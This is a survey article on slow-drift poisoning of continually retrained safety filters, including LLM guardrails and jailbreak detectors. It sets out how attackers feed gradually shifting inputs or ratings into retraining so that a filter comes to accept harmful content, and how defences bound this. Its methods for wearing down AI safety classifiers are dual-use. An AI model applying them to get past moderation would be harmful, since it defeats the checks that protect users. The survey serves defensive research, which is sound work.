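# Slow drift attacks on continually retrained safety classifiers and moderation filters

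## How filters are retrained and where an attacker can enter

In a slow drift attack, an attacker tries to make a safety filter accept something harmful by sending it a long series of inputs that each look acceptable, so that regular retraining gradually shifts what the filter accepts. Security researchers also call this a "boiling frog" attack, after the fable of the frog that stays put while the water slowly heats. It is a form of poisoning, which means influencing a model through its training data.

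A filter is any model that allows, flags or blocks an input. Spam filters and malware detectors are older examples. Newer ones are moderation models, which screen posts for abuse, and jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to make a language model do what it was trained to refuse. Companies that offer language models often use a separate, much smaller model as the filter, called a "guardrail". *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in use at the security company Sangfor. It has 1.7 billion parameters, marks each conversation as harmful or harmless, and adds a harm category and a written justification.

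Such a model can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful input that the filter accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful inputs that it accepts. If the filter accepts 20 of 1,000 harmful posts, the rate is 2%. A false positive is a harmless input that the filter rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless inputs that it rejects. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% matters in practice, because a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would reject 1,000 of them.

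### Why developers retrain filters

Spam, malware and abuse change, partly because the people behind them want to get past the filter, so a fixed model gets worse over time. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found that an unchanged jailbreak detector's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months.

The guardrail at Sangfor failed in two ways. It missed familiar kinds of harmful requests when users rewrote them in new forms, such as classical Chinese or mathematical symbols. It also missed requests with ordinary wording when they concerned subjects it hadn't been trained on. For example, a bank that used the guardrail noticed that it let through requests for help with gambling.

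Developers may also retrain a filter because a model it depends on has changed. Some filters take embeddings as input, the numerical representations that another model produces from a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that minimal updates to that model can silently break a toxicity classifier that depends on it, and recommends making retraining mandatory after every such update.

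*LiSA* (2026) notes that most guardrails stay largely fixed once they are in use, and that repeated retraining is often impractical where failures are rare and feedback consists of occasional user reports. It proposes keeping the model fixed and turning those reports into reusable structure around it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system whose operators mostly refine a written list of user intents and leave the classifier alone. These designs reduce an attacker's opportunities but probably don't eliminate them, because what users send and report still affects what the filter does next.

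### One retraining round

A retraining round is one cycle of collecting new data, labelling it, updating the filter, testing the result and putting the new version into use. An outsider can influence nearly every step, though how much varies a lot from step to step.

Collection is the stage most open to attackers, because the raw material is what people send. Sangfor's security staff gather new attack techniques from client feedback, internal exercises, recent papers and security forums. Their system also scans live traffic for conversations unusually far from everything in the training set, groups them, and passes a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. Anyone who can write to the service can add to that traffic. To limit how much of the collected sample one party can supply, *Persona Guardrail* records where examples come from, removes duplicates and caps the number drawn from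 any single source in its samples of live traffic.

At the labelling step, people or software decide which of the collected inputs are harmful. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) notes that when trained staff label by hand, it is often safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose the label. Hand labelling is slow and expensive, so many teams instead use anti-virus verdicts, users' reports and ratings, or the filter's own decisions. Piet and colleagues tested the last of these, called self-labelling, with weekly retraining. Ratings are the easiest of these substitutes to manipulate. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how outsiders could draw undesirable answers from a model that learns from its users, reward those answers with a "thumbs up", and gradually shift the model's behaviour without any access to the company's systems.

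Control over labels helps an attacker, but correct labels are not a complete defence. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A careful person would label the earlier message harmless because it is not a sales pitch. A simple filter that only counts words cannot tell the two messages apart, so it learns to treat the later advert as harmless too. This is called clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker picks the examples and someone else labels them.

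Outsiders usually cannot reach the update itself. Developers fit the model to the new data plus some or all of the old, and an attacker's influence depends largely on the fraction of the new training data they supply, commonly written ν. Some systems reduce this influence further. At Sangfor, a language model writes about 4,000 synthetic training examples per round from a description of the problem and 30 or more illustrative cases, so raw traffic does not go straight into the training set. But each new version starts from the previous one, which also helps select the data, so a mistake that enters in one round can carry over into the next.

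The retrained filter is then tested. If the test examples come from the same week's traffic as the training data, the attacker has written some of them too. *Persona Guardrail* addresses a version of this problem by keeping near-duplicates and variants of one attack campaign together, so that they cannot appear in both the pool that prompts a change and the pool used to evaluate it.

When a new version is released, outsiders can learn what it blocks by sending it inputs. They also have to time the attack so that the filter retrains on their preparatory messages before the real campaign begins. Barreno and colleagues regard this timing requirement as the main limitation of their spam example.

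The speed of retraining matters to both defenders and attackers. Sangfor's manual process took from a few days to a couple of weeks for each new threat, while its automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Defenders can respond to new threats much sooner, but an attacker who needs many rounds of retraining also waits less between them, and each round may get less human attention.

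### Poisoning, evasion and the two kinds of error

The spammer in the example above changes the filter, whereas a spammer who misspells a word to get one message through evades the filter without changing it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls attacks that influence training "causative" and those that do not "exploratory". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar division, placing poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. These stages overlap when a filter retrains every week, because the traffic it screens becomes training data within days.

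Barreno and colleagues also classify attacks by their effect. An "integrity" attack gets harmful inputs accepted, which are false negatives. An "availability" attack makes the system unusable, usually through false positives in the 2010 version of the taxonomy. In one of their examples, the attacker mixes ordinary words into spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block normal mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker limited to 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. The taxonomy also includes a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class.

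In the 2006 paper, "availability" covered attacks that cause so many errors of both kinds that operators give up on the system. NIST applies the term to any disruption of other people's access to a service, including poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs and attacks that only slow it down. Because these definitions differ, it is safer to say which error rate an attack raises. Slow drift attacks on safety filters mostly aim to raise the false negative rate, although someone could use the same method to get a rival's posts blocked.

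Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they list three cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mis-train Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to the malware-analysis service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, which is too fast to count as slow drift. All three attacks relied on operators continuing to update the model with outside input.

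### Concept drift

A filter's data would change even if nobody attacked it. The general name for this is concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a change, between a starting point and an end point, in the joint distribution p(x, y) of incoming inputs x and their correct labels y. Because p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), either factor or both can change.

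A change in p(x), or "virtual" drift, means that different inputs arrive. For example, a student forum fills up with questions about exams in May, but the definition of abuse stays the same. A change in p(y|x), or "real" drift, means that the right answer for the same input has changed, as when a regulator bans a product and the filter should start blocking adverts for it that were previously harmless. Detecting real drift typically requires labels, while virtual drift can be detected without them.

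Drift also varies in pace. Abrupt drift starts and ends at the same point in time. In gradual drift, as Cerqueira and colleagues use the term, the old and new distributions coexist for a while before the new one takes over. In incremental drift, a single distribution changes continuously. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) makes the same distinction but notes that some authors use "concept drift" only for the continuous kinds and call an abrupt change "concept shift".

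In a slow drift attack, the attacker's posts change p(x) but not the true p(y|x), because a scam remains a scam however many similar-looking posts surround it. Piet and colleagues make the same assumption about jailbreaks, that the mix of prompts changes over time but the correct label of a given prompt does not. The attack does change the relation between inputs and labels that the filter learns, either because some of the new labels are wrong or because the filter generalises too far from correct ones. To notice this, a team needs correct labels from a source other than the filter, and a team that relies on self-labelling doesn't have them.

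According to CPO Magazine, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from CISA, the FBI and other security agencies in the United States and allied countries, associates ordinary drift with a slow decline in accuracy and deliberate poisoning with sharp spikes. That rule may be sensible for clumsy attacks, but under it a patient attacker's slow poisoning would look like ordinary drift.

### What makes an attack a slow drift attack

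A slow drift attack works only if the filter learns from new traffic, the attacker can add data, and each step is small enough for the system to accept. The attacker does not need to edit existing data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) compares this to having "append" permission on a file without "write" permission. The detector Kloft and Laskov analysed enforces the limit on step size by discarding any point it considers abnormal and learning only from the rest. They also proved bounds on how far such an attack can get under different constraints.

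In this example, a forum bans adverts for counterfeit watches. Its filter scores every post from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at 0.5 or above. Staff retrain the filter each Sunday, treating every post that it accepted and nobody reported as harmless. A seller's advert initially scores 0.90, so the filter blocks it. For five weeks, the seller posts other things that the filter accepts, starting with ordinary talk about watches and getting a little closer to the advert each week. For simplicity, each retraining lowers the score of all such posts by 0.09.

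| Week | Seller's posts, scored by the filter in use | Same posts, scored by the original filter | The advert, after Sunday's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The filter in use blocked none of the seller's posts, though the original filter would have blocked all of them from the second week on. After the fifth Sunday, the filter in use accepted the advert. Staff who compare each version in the table with the one before find a change of 0.09 every time, and only a comparison with the first version shows the full 0.45. This is one reason that gradual attacks on a continuously trained model may be difficult to detect, a difficulty Barreno and colleagues warned about in 2006. Real filters don't change this evenly, however. One seller's posts may be too small a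 share of the week's data to matter, and Barreno and colleagues expected it to be harder to mis-train a filter on words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

People use similar terms for a user who wears down a chatbot within a single conversation, starting innocently and asking for slightly more with each message. This changes the model's input but no weights, so the next user meets the same model and filter as before. NIST's scheme groups it with attacks on a deployed model, and Piet and colleagues exclude attacks spread over several messages from their study. The conversation can still affect later versions of the filter if the operator collects the transcript for the next retraining round and labels it harmless because the filter let it pass.

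## How far small steps can move a retrained detector

The watch example used a steady drop of 0.09 per round for convenience. For a real filter, the size of each step and the total distance an attacker can cover depend on how the model learns. Researchers have worked out both for one simple model, the centroid detector.

### The centroid detector

A centroid detector turns each input into a point in space, for instance by counting how often it contains each short string of characters. The mean of the training points is the detector's centre, c. The detector accepts a new input x if it lies within a ball of fixed radius r around c, and otherwise flags it as abnormal. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the study of attacks on such detectors to the design of virus and intrusion detection systems, and credits the first analysis to Blaine Nelson and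 Anthony Joseph's work in 2005 and 2006.

Retraining uses only accepted points and moves the centre but not the radius. Kloft and Laskov note that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms, and that if the detector learned its own radius, attackers could poison that too.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target A that lies outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data. They measure progress by the displacement D, the distance in radii that the centre has moved towards A. If A starts 2.5 radii from the centre, it is 1.5 radii beyond the boundary, so the attack needs a displacement of 1.5.

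Suppose the detector holds n points with centre c, and the attacker adds one more, x. The new centre is c + (x − c)/(n + 1). The attacker wants to move the centre towards A, but the detector rejects any x farther than r from c. The best choice is therefore the point on the straight line from c to A at distance r from c. A point closer to c would move the centre less, and any other point at distance r would move it partly sideways. The accepted region moves with the centre, so the next point can lie slightly closer to A.

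### Keeping all the data or forgetting some of it

If the detector keeps everything it has ever accepted, the first attack point adds 1/(n + 1) to the displacement, the next adds 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points the total is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Nelson and Joseph published this logarithmic result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave another proof. The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement of D. Moving the detector one more radius requires its whole store of data to grow by a factor of about 2.7, because each new point has less effect as the store grows.

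Many detectors instead keep a window of fixed size n and drop an old point whenever a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov compare several rules for choosing what to drop. The easiest to analyse is "average-out", which subtracts the current mean in place of any particular point. Each attack point then adds exactly 1/n, so D = i/n. Kloft and Laskov also proved that dropping a random point gives the same result on average. For n = 1,000, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs the following numbers of points:

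| Required displacement, in radii | All data kept | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

A team that trains on "the last four weeks" drops the oldest points first. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as similar to average-out. The attack's progress is also linear in the long run, but twice as fast as under average-out. Once attack points fill the window, they are on average half a window old, and the newest one always lies a full radius ahead of the centre. The centre therefore moves one radius every half window, or two radii for every n points.

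Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that drops the stored point most similar to the new one, using a window of 100 points and 500 attack points. The attack again progressed linearly, and it progressed faster as they increased the number of dimensions. In high dimensions this rule did worse than average-out, although it sounds safer because it should preserve variety.

Forgetting old data therefore helps a detector adapt but makes it less secure, although the difference is smaller for nearby targets than the table suggests. Moving the centre by 0.2 radii takes about 221 attack points with all data kept and 200 with a window. A long memory improves security more by letting n grow. A detector that has stored 1,000 clean points a week for a year holds 52,000, and moving it by 0.2 radii takes about 11,500 attack points. But it also adapts more slowly to legitimate change. If the mean of the clean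 inputs moved slightly, 1,000 new points would take the average-out detector about 63% of the way to the new mean and the year-old detector only 2%. Kloft and Laskov consider keeping everything impractical for this reason, and suggest a large window as a compromise.

### Why more rounds make the attack cheaper

These results assume that the detector updates after every point, while most filters retrain in batches. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in retraining rounds. Every point sent in a round has to fall inside the ball as it stood when the round began, so one round can move the centre by at most one radius, however many points the attacker sends.

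Sending everything at once is also wasteful, since early points stay in the training data and make the centre harder to move later. The best plan is to make the total amount of data grow by the same factor in each round. If the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything, extending their calculation gives a minimum of n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1] attack points over T rounds. With n = 1,000, a displacement of one radius takes 3,000 points over two rounds, about 2,050 over five and 1,870 over ten. As the number of rounds grows, the total falls towards the 1,718 in the table, so an attacker on this detector would have a reason to go slowly even with no risk of being noticed.

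### How clean data pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Kloft and Laskov next let each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from ordinary users otherwise. They assume that the ordinary users' clean points still average to the original centre. At first, they also assume that the detector accepts all the clean points, even after the ball has moved.

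With a window of n points and the average-out rule, an attack point adds 1/n to the displacement. A clean point lies on average D radii behind the current centre, so it takes D/n away. The expected change per new point is therefore

[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

The attacker's push stays constant while the pull from clean data grows with D. They cancel when D = ν/(1 − ν), which is simply the number of attack points per clean point. Solving the recursion from a start at zero gives the expected displacement after i new points, hostile and clean together:

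E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1 − ν).

The factor in square brackets is always below 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν). This ceiling is 0.053 radii for a share of 5%, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%. Sending more points at the same share eventually adds little displacement. At a 5% share, the centre covers 61% of the distance to the ceiling in the first n new points and 99% in the first 5n.

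On average, then, the attack never reaches a target more than ν/(1 − ν) radii beyond the boundary. One sentence in Kloft and Laskov's paper reverses this inequality, but their formulas and experiments use the correct condition. To reach a target D radii beyond the boundary, the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D).

Changing the window size or keeping all the data doesn't change the ceiling, but it does change how soon the centre reaches it. If the attacker supplies 20% of the new points and the detector starts with 1,000 points, the centre reaches 90% of the ceiling after about 2,900 new points with a window, and after about 16,800 if the detector keeps all the data.

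The ceiling also applies only to the average. Individual runs fluctuate, and a persistent attacker needs only one favorable fluctuation. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 5%, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. For a window of 100,000, the figure is about 0.0024 radii. In their simulation of 500,000 steps with this larger window and a 5% share, the displacement closely followed the predicted curve.

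### Stopping when false positives rise

In practice the detector does reject clean points once the ball has moved far enough. Those points no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false positive rate. If the detector rejects more than this share of clean inputs, the system assumes an attack and resets the centre to a known safe position, a simple form of rollback. With this rule the expected displacement is at most

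[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

Setting α to zero gives the earlier ceiling again. The limit matters most when the attacker's share is small:

| Attacker's share | Ceiling with α = 0 | With α = 0.5% | With α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.389 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.222 |

The proof also requires clean data to be spread symmetrically around the original centre along the attack direction, because otherwise a reset could itself help the attacker.

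α must be high enough that ordinary fluctuations don't keep shutting down learning, but low enough to stop the attack. The operator also needs enough data to estimate the rate before the new points reach the detector. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, and releasing it for training only after checking the rate. This works if the operator can tell which rejected inputs were clean, which is easier for a web server with few attacks than for a filter that receives abuse all day.

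### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests and represented each by the three-byte strings it contained. Their targets were 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They set the radius so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal requests.

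In one experiment, the detector kept 250 training points and dropped the stored point nearest to each new one. The attacker controlled all the new data and succeeded with every exploit after replacing between 2% and 35% of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 points. Progress was about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, partly because an attacker has to build real requests and often can't produce the ideal point.

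With 1,000 training points, the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary. The critical share, which is the smallest share of the new data with which an attack should succeed, ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. It was above 13% for 15 of the 20 exploits.

Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks with the exploits at either end of this range. The farthest one, which targets a Microsoft web server, had a predicted threshold of 15.2%. The attack failed at a share of 14% and succeeded at 16%. The nearest exploit had a predicted threshold of 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. They also measured false positives during simulated attacks and judged α = 0.5% a workable limit that would not keep interrupting normal operation.

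This is good evidence that the formula describes the detector, but weaker evidence about a detector in daily use, because the simulation drew its clean requests from a fixed pool, so they could not drift over the weeks as real traffic does. The number of hostile inputs needed to reach the critical shares depends on how busy the service is. A forum with 1,000 clean posts in a given period would reach them with 58 to 179 hostile posts, which one person could write. A service with a million clean prompts a day would reach them with 58,000 to 179,000 hostile prompts a day.

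### Where the assumptions give way

Clean data holds the detector near its original centre only if the clean data itself stays there. If ordinary traffic drifts by 0.1 radii towards the farthest exploit in the test, the attacker needs to move the detector only the remaining 0.079 radii, and the critical share falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. An attacker can wait for such a drift or choose a target that lies in its path.

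An attacker's share of the incoming posts can rise even if the attacker sends no more of them. An attacker who sends 100 posts an hour to a forum that receives 1,900 clean ones supplies 5% of the total. If the clean posts fall to 100 an hour at night, that share rises to 50%. With a window of 1,000 posts, the expected displacement then passes 0.179 radii within about two hours, although the daytime ceiling is 0.053. A window that always covers several whole days would smooth out most of this variation. Capping the data taken from each source also helps, provided that the attacker can't open more accounts.

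Modelling clean data as a single ball around a mean is probably the least realistic assumption for a modern moderation model. In a centroid detector, every clean point pulls on the same centre, so harmless messages about football help keep the boundary near scams in place. A neural classifier can change its answer in one small region and leave the rest almost unchanged. If clean users rarely send anything in that region, there may be little clean data to pull the model back.

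The false positive alarm has a similar weakness. A ball of fixed size that moves towards the target must stop covering some inputs on the other side, and false positives there can reveal the attack. A more flexible filter could begin to accept the target while still accepting every harmless input, so its false positive rate would not rise.

Some assumptions err on the side of caution by overstating the attacker's abilities. Real attackers seldom know the model's exact state, and they may be unable to write an input that corresponds to the ideal point. Kloft and Laskov accept this exaggeration because underestimating attackers would be more dangerous.

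### Attackers who plan ahead

Later work extended the question to detectors that learn from labelled examples. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied linear classifiers that adjust their weights after each example in a stream. A linear classifier adds up the weighted features of an input and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker in the study knows the whole stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples anywhere in it, which gives it more power than an attacker who can only add posts.

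The experiments used four data sets, including a collection of spam, with streams of 400 examples. Attacks that took account of the order of the data did more damage than simple label flipping or attacks designed for an unordered training set. The best place in the stream to alter examples depended on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly and only the final classifier mattered to the attacker, the best attacks altered examples near the end of the stream. When the rate fell quickly, they altered examples near the start.

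Classifiers whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, whereas keeping all the data protects centroid detectors by making each new point count for less. The results probably differ because of who controls the earliest data. Nelson and Joseph's detector has n clean points before the attack begins, while Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can alter the early examples that carry the most weight. Keeping old data therefore helps only if the oldest of it is clean. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights over many recent steps, but they leave open whether averaging is secure.

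*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker can see future examples. It treats poisoning as an optimal control problem, in which the attacker chooses actions over time to minimise a total penalty. The state is the current model together with the next incoming example, and the action is to alter that example. Each step adds one penalty for the size of the alteration and another for the model's distance from where the attacker wants it, with later penalties counting slightly less.

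If a centroid detector updates after every point and either keeps all data or uses the average-out rule, an attacker who always takes the best next step also does best in the long run. Zhang and colleagues showed that this isn't true of other learners. In a 500-step test on artificial data, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with the data left alone and 3,372 with a greedy attack that minimised only the immediate cost. Planning 100 steps ahead cut it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 for a hypothetical attacker who knew all the future data. On ten real data sets, the greedy attack again did little better than no attack, while planning matched perfect foresight on the seven where the attacker could look 80 steps ahead.

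The planning attackers made large changes early on and then small ones to hold the model in place. Zhang and colleagues penalized large alterations but didn't prohibit them, so their results don't show how much planning would help in a slow drift attack. The results suggest that keeping traffic secret offers limited protection, because the attacker started without knowing how the data was distributed and estimated it from samples.

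*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of control problem for defence. In its setup, each new example is hostile with a fixed probability, and the attacker sees everything the learner has done so far. The paper proves an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average gain. To calculate it, the defender picks any function that assigns a number to each possible state of the model. For every state and every permitted attack point, the defender adds the attacker's immediate gain to the expected change in that number. The largest sum is a valid limit, and a well-chosen function makes it tight.

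Their attacker must choose points from a fixed set, while the ball in Kloft and Laskov's model moves with the centre. If a centroid detector trained only on points within r of its original centre, the ceiling on its movement would fall from ν/(1 − ν) radii to ν radii. A 50% share could then move it half a radius instead of a whole one, and an attacker with complete control could move it at most one radius. But the detector could never learn from legitimate inputs outside the original ball.

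### Why large neural filters have no comparable bound

The general theorem of Bose and colleagues covers any model that learns step by step, but finding the largest sum is itself hard. They found it for mean estimation and linear classifiers, and left broader kinds of model to future work. No published result appears to give a useful limit of this kind for a large neural classifier that is repeatedly retrained.

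The centroid detector is easy to analyse because each accepted point can move the centre only a known maximum distance, and the attack can be measured as progress along one line. In a neural network, the effect of an example depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier example and on their order. Finding the worst case means searching through possible sequences of data and training the network on each one.

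In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can change only the training labels and wants one particular input misclassified. They proved that calculating a data set's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They calculated lower and upper bounds instead.

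In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. They achieved exact results for small linear models. Faster methods exist for larger models, but they overestimate the effect of poisoning at each training step, and the resulting bounds can be too loose to be useful. The exact guarantee also covers only one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of data, while a filter that retrains every week goes through a new run each time.

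*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), another recent theoretical paper, derives exact formulas for a simpler attack in which each training sample is poisoned independently with a fixed probability. An attacker in a retraining loop can instead see what the latest version accepts and choose the next inputs accordingly. The available evidence about how far such an attacker can get against the filters companies now use therefore comes from experiments.

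## Experiments with gradual poisoning of detectors

The name "boiling frog" comes from experiments on a detector that monitors the main lines of a network for unusual traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could mis-train this detector within one week or, less noticeably, over several weeks. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) described the attacks in more detail and proposed a defence.

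### A network detector with weekly retraining

In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. On a large internet provider's network, the flood appears as a surge along one route between two cities. The provider can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but many routes share each link, so a surge on one route can be hard to see.

The detector looks for unusual combinations of link volumes instead. Every five minutes it records the traffic on all links, which gives one point in a space with one dimension per link. Links that share routes tend to get busy together, so the points lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that surface by picking the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene,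 an American research network, four directions captured most of the variation.

The detector treats those four directions as normal. It splits each new measurement into a part within the surface and a leftover part, the residual. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

To prepare a flood, the attacker sends fake traffic, or "chaff", along the same route in varying amounts. This adds variance in the direction of the planned flood, and PCA tilts the surface towards it. Suppose a flood of size δ initially points at right angles to the surface, so that all of it is in the residual. If the chaff tilts the surface until the angle is only 30 degrees, the flood adds δ · sin 30° = δ/2 to the residual, and the squared length of this contribution falls to a quarter of what it was. The attacker can then send roughly twice as much traffic before the alarm goes off.

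Each training point in this study described all the traffic in a five-minute slot, so the attacker changed points that would have existed anyway, whereas an attack on a centroid detector adds new ones. The attacker controlled one entry point to the network and could add traffic there but not delay or delete anyone else's.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the tests more fully. They used Abilene traffic recorded over 24 weeks in 2004, covering 144 routes between 12 locations. The main experiments trained the detector on one week of traffic and tested it on the next, with a simulated flood on every route in every five-minute slot, or about 290,000 floods in all. They measured success by the false negative rate.

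On clean data the detector missed about 4% of the floods. A week of chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10% raised this to 24% in the 2008 paper and 28% in Nelson's later account. This attacker knew only how much traffic was currently passing through the entry point, and added more chaff when it was busy. Adding chaff at random was less effective. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same 10% increase, although Nelson considers that much knowledge impossible in practice. With 20% chaff from the attacker who knew only the local traffic, the detector did little better than random guessing at any alarm threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more than four directions did not protect it.

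### Why starting from scratch did not help

A 10% jump in traffic within a week might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts with less chaff and adds more each week.

They assumed that the operator trains a new model every week, using only the previous week's measurements and leaving out any that the old model flagged. No weights pass from one version to the next, but an attack can still build up because the old model's flags determine which measurements the new one is trained on. If the first week's chaff is too small to trigger an alarm, it stays in the training data, and the next model treats that amount as normal. The attacker can then add slightly more. Throwing away older data makes this easier, as it does with centroid detectors.

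Because of the detector's short memory, one week of clean training data would produce a clean model, so the attacker has to keep adding chaff until just before the flood.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that when traffic volume rose by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. It also finds that the gradual approach greatly reduces the amount of chaff and makes the attack only moderately longer. The two-page paper doesn't give the initial amount of chaff, which matters as much as the growth rate. If the 5% growth applied only to the chaff, the third week's dose would be just about 10% larger than the first. Nelson compares growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. The two faster schedules raised the false negative rate substantially within a few weeks, while the slower ones needed many weeks but were harder to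 notice.

The multi-week results come from simulated traffic, because the real six-month record was too unstable for this test. Ordinary traffic stays steady in the simulation, so a rise in the false negative rate must come from the chaff. But the simulation does not show how often ordinary changes on a real network would undo or help the attack. The single-week results, which used real traffic with artificial chaff and floods, are stronger evidence that the detector was vulnerable at all.

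### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to poison because it relies on variance, which depends on squared distances, so a few extreme measurements can count for more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values hardly affect. It is the median of the distances between each value and the median of the data.

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the median absolute deviation is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 44. The median absolute deviation has a breakdown point of 50%, so an attacker must control half the data to change it without limit, though one with a smaller share can still shift it somewhat.

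Their detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation. It also needed a new alarm threshold, because the original assumed that residuals follow a normal distribution. The real residuals included more large values than a normal distribution would produce, and with the new directions the old threshold would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of it. It also uses medians to estimate the distribution's centre and spread, so that chaff can't easily push the threshold up.

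For any given amount of chaff in a single week, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as the original detector. With 10% chaff and local knowledge, roughly 14% of floods evaded ANTIDOTE, compared with 28% for the original detector. The 14% rate is still almost four times the original detector's evasion rate on clean data.

On clean data, ANTIDOTE had almost the same false negative and false positive rates as the original PCA detector, but it is harder to compute. PCA has an efficient exact solution, whereas ANTIDOTE approximates its directions by trying many candidates and refining the best.

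### Systems that update after every input

A weekly retraining schedule gives operators a regular chance to inspect the data. Many systems have no such pause, and several research groups have tested gradual poisoning on them.

One example is a network coordinate system, which helps computers in a file-sharing network find nearby partners. Each computer has a position in an imaginary space, and the distance between two positions predicts how long a message between them would take. The computers keep adjusting their positions as they measure message delays. An attacker can join the network and report false information. To counter this, earlier researchers had proposed rejecting reports that looked like outliers.

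In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012, first presented in 2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues defeated these defences with false reports that passed as normal. They found that the attack disrupted the coordinates more than the cruder attacks the defences were built to stop, and concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such a system. An attacker doesn't need to know much about anyone else's data, since a participant can lie about its own position and delays.

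Face recognition systems can have the same weakness. Some use a form of self-labelling, updating a user's stored template after each successful login to keep recognising people as they age or change their appearance.

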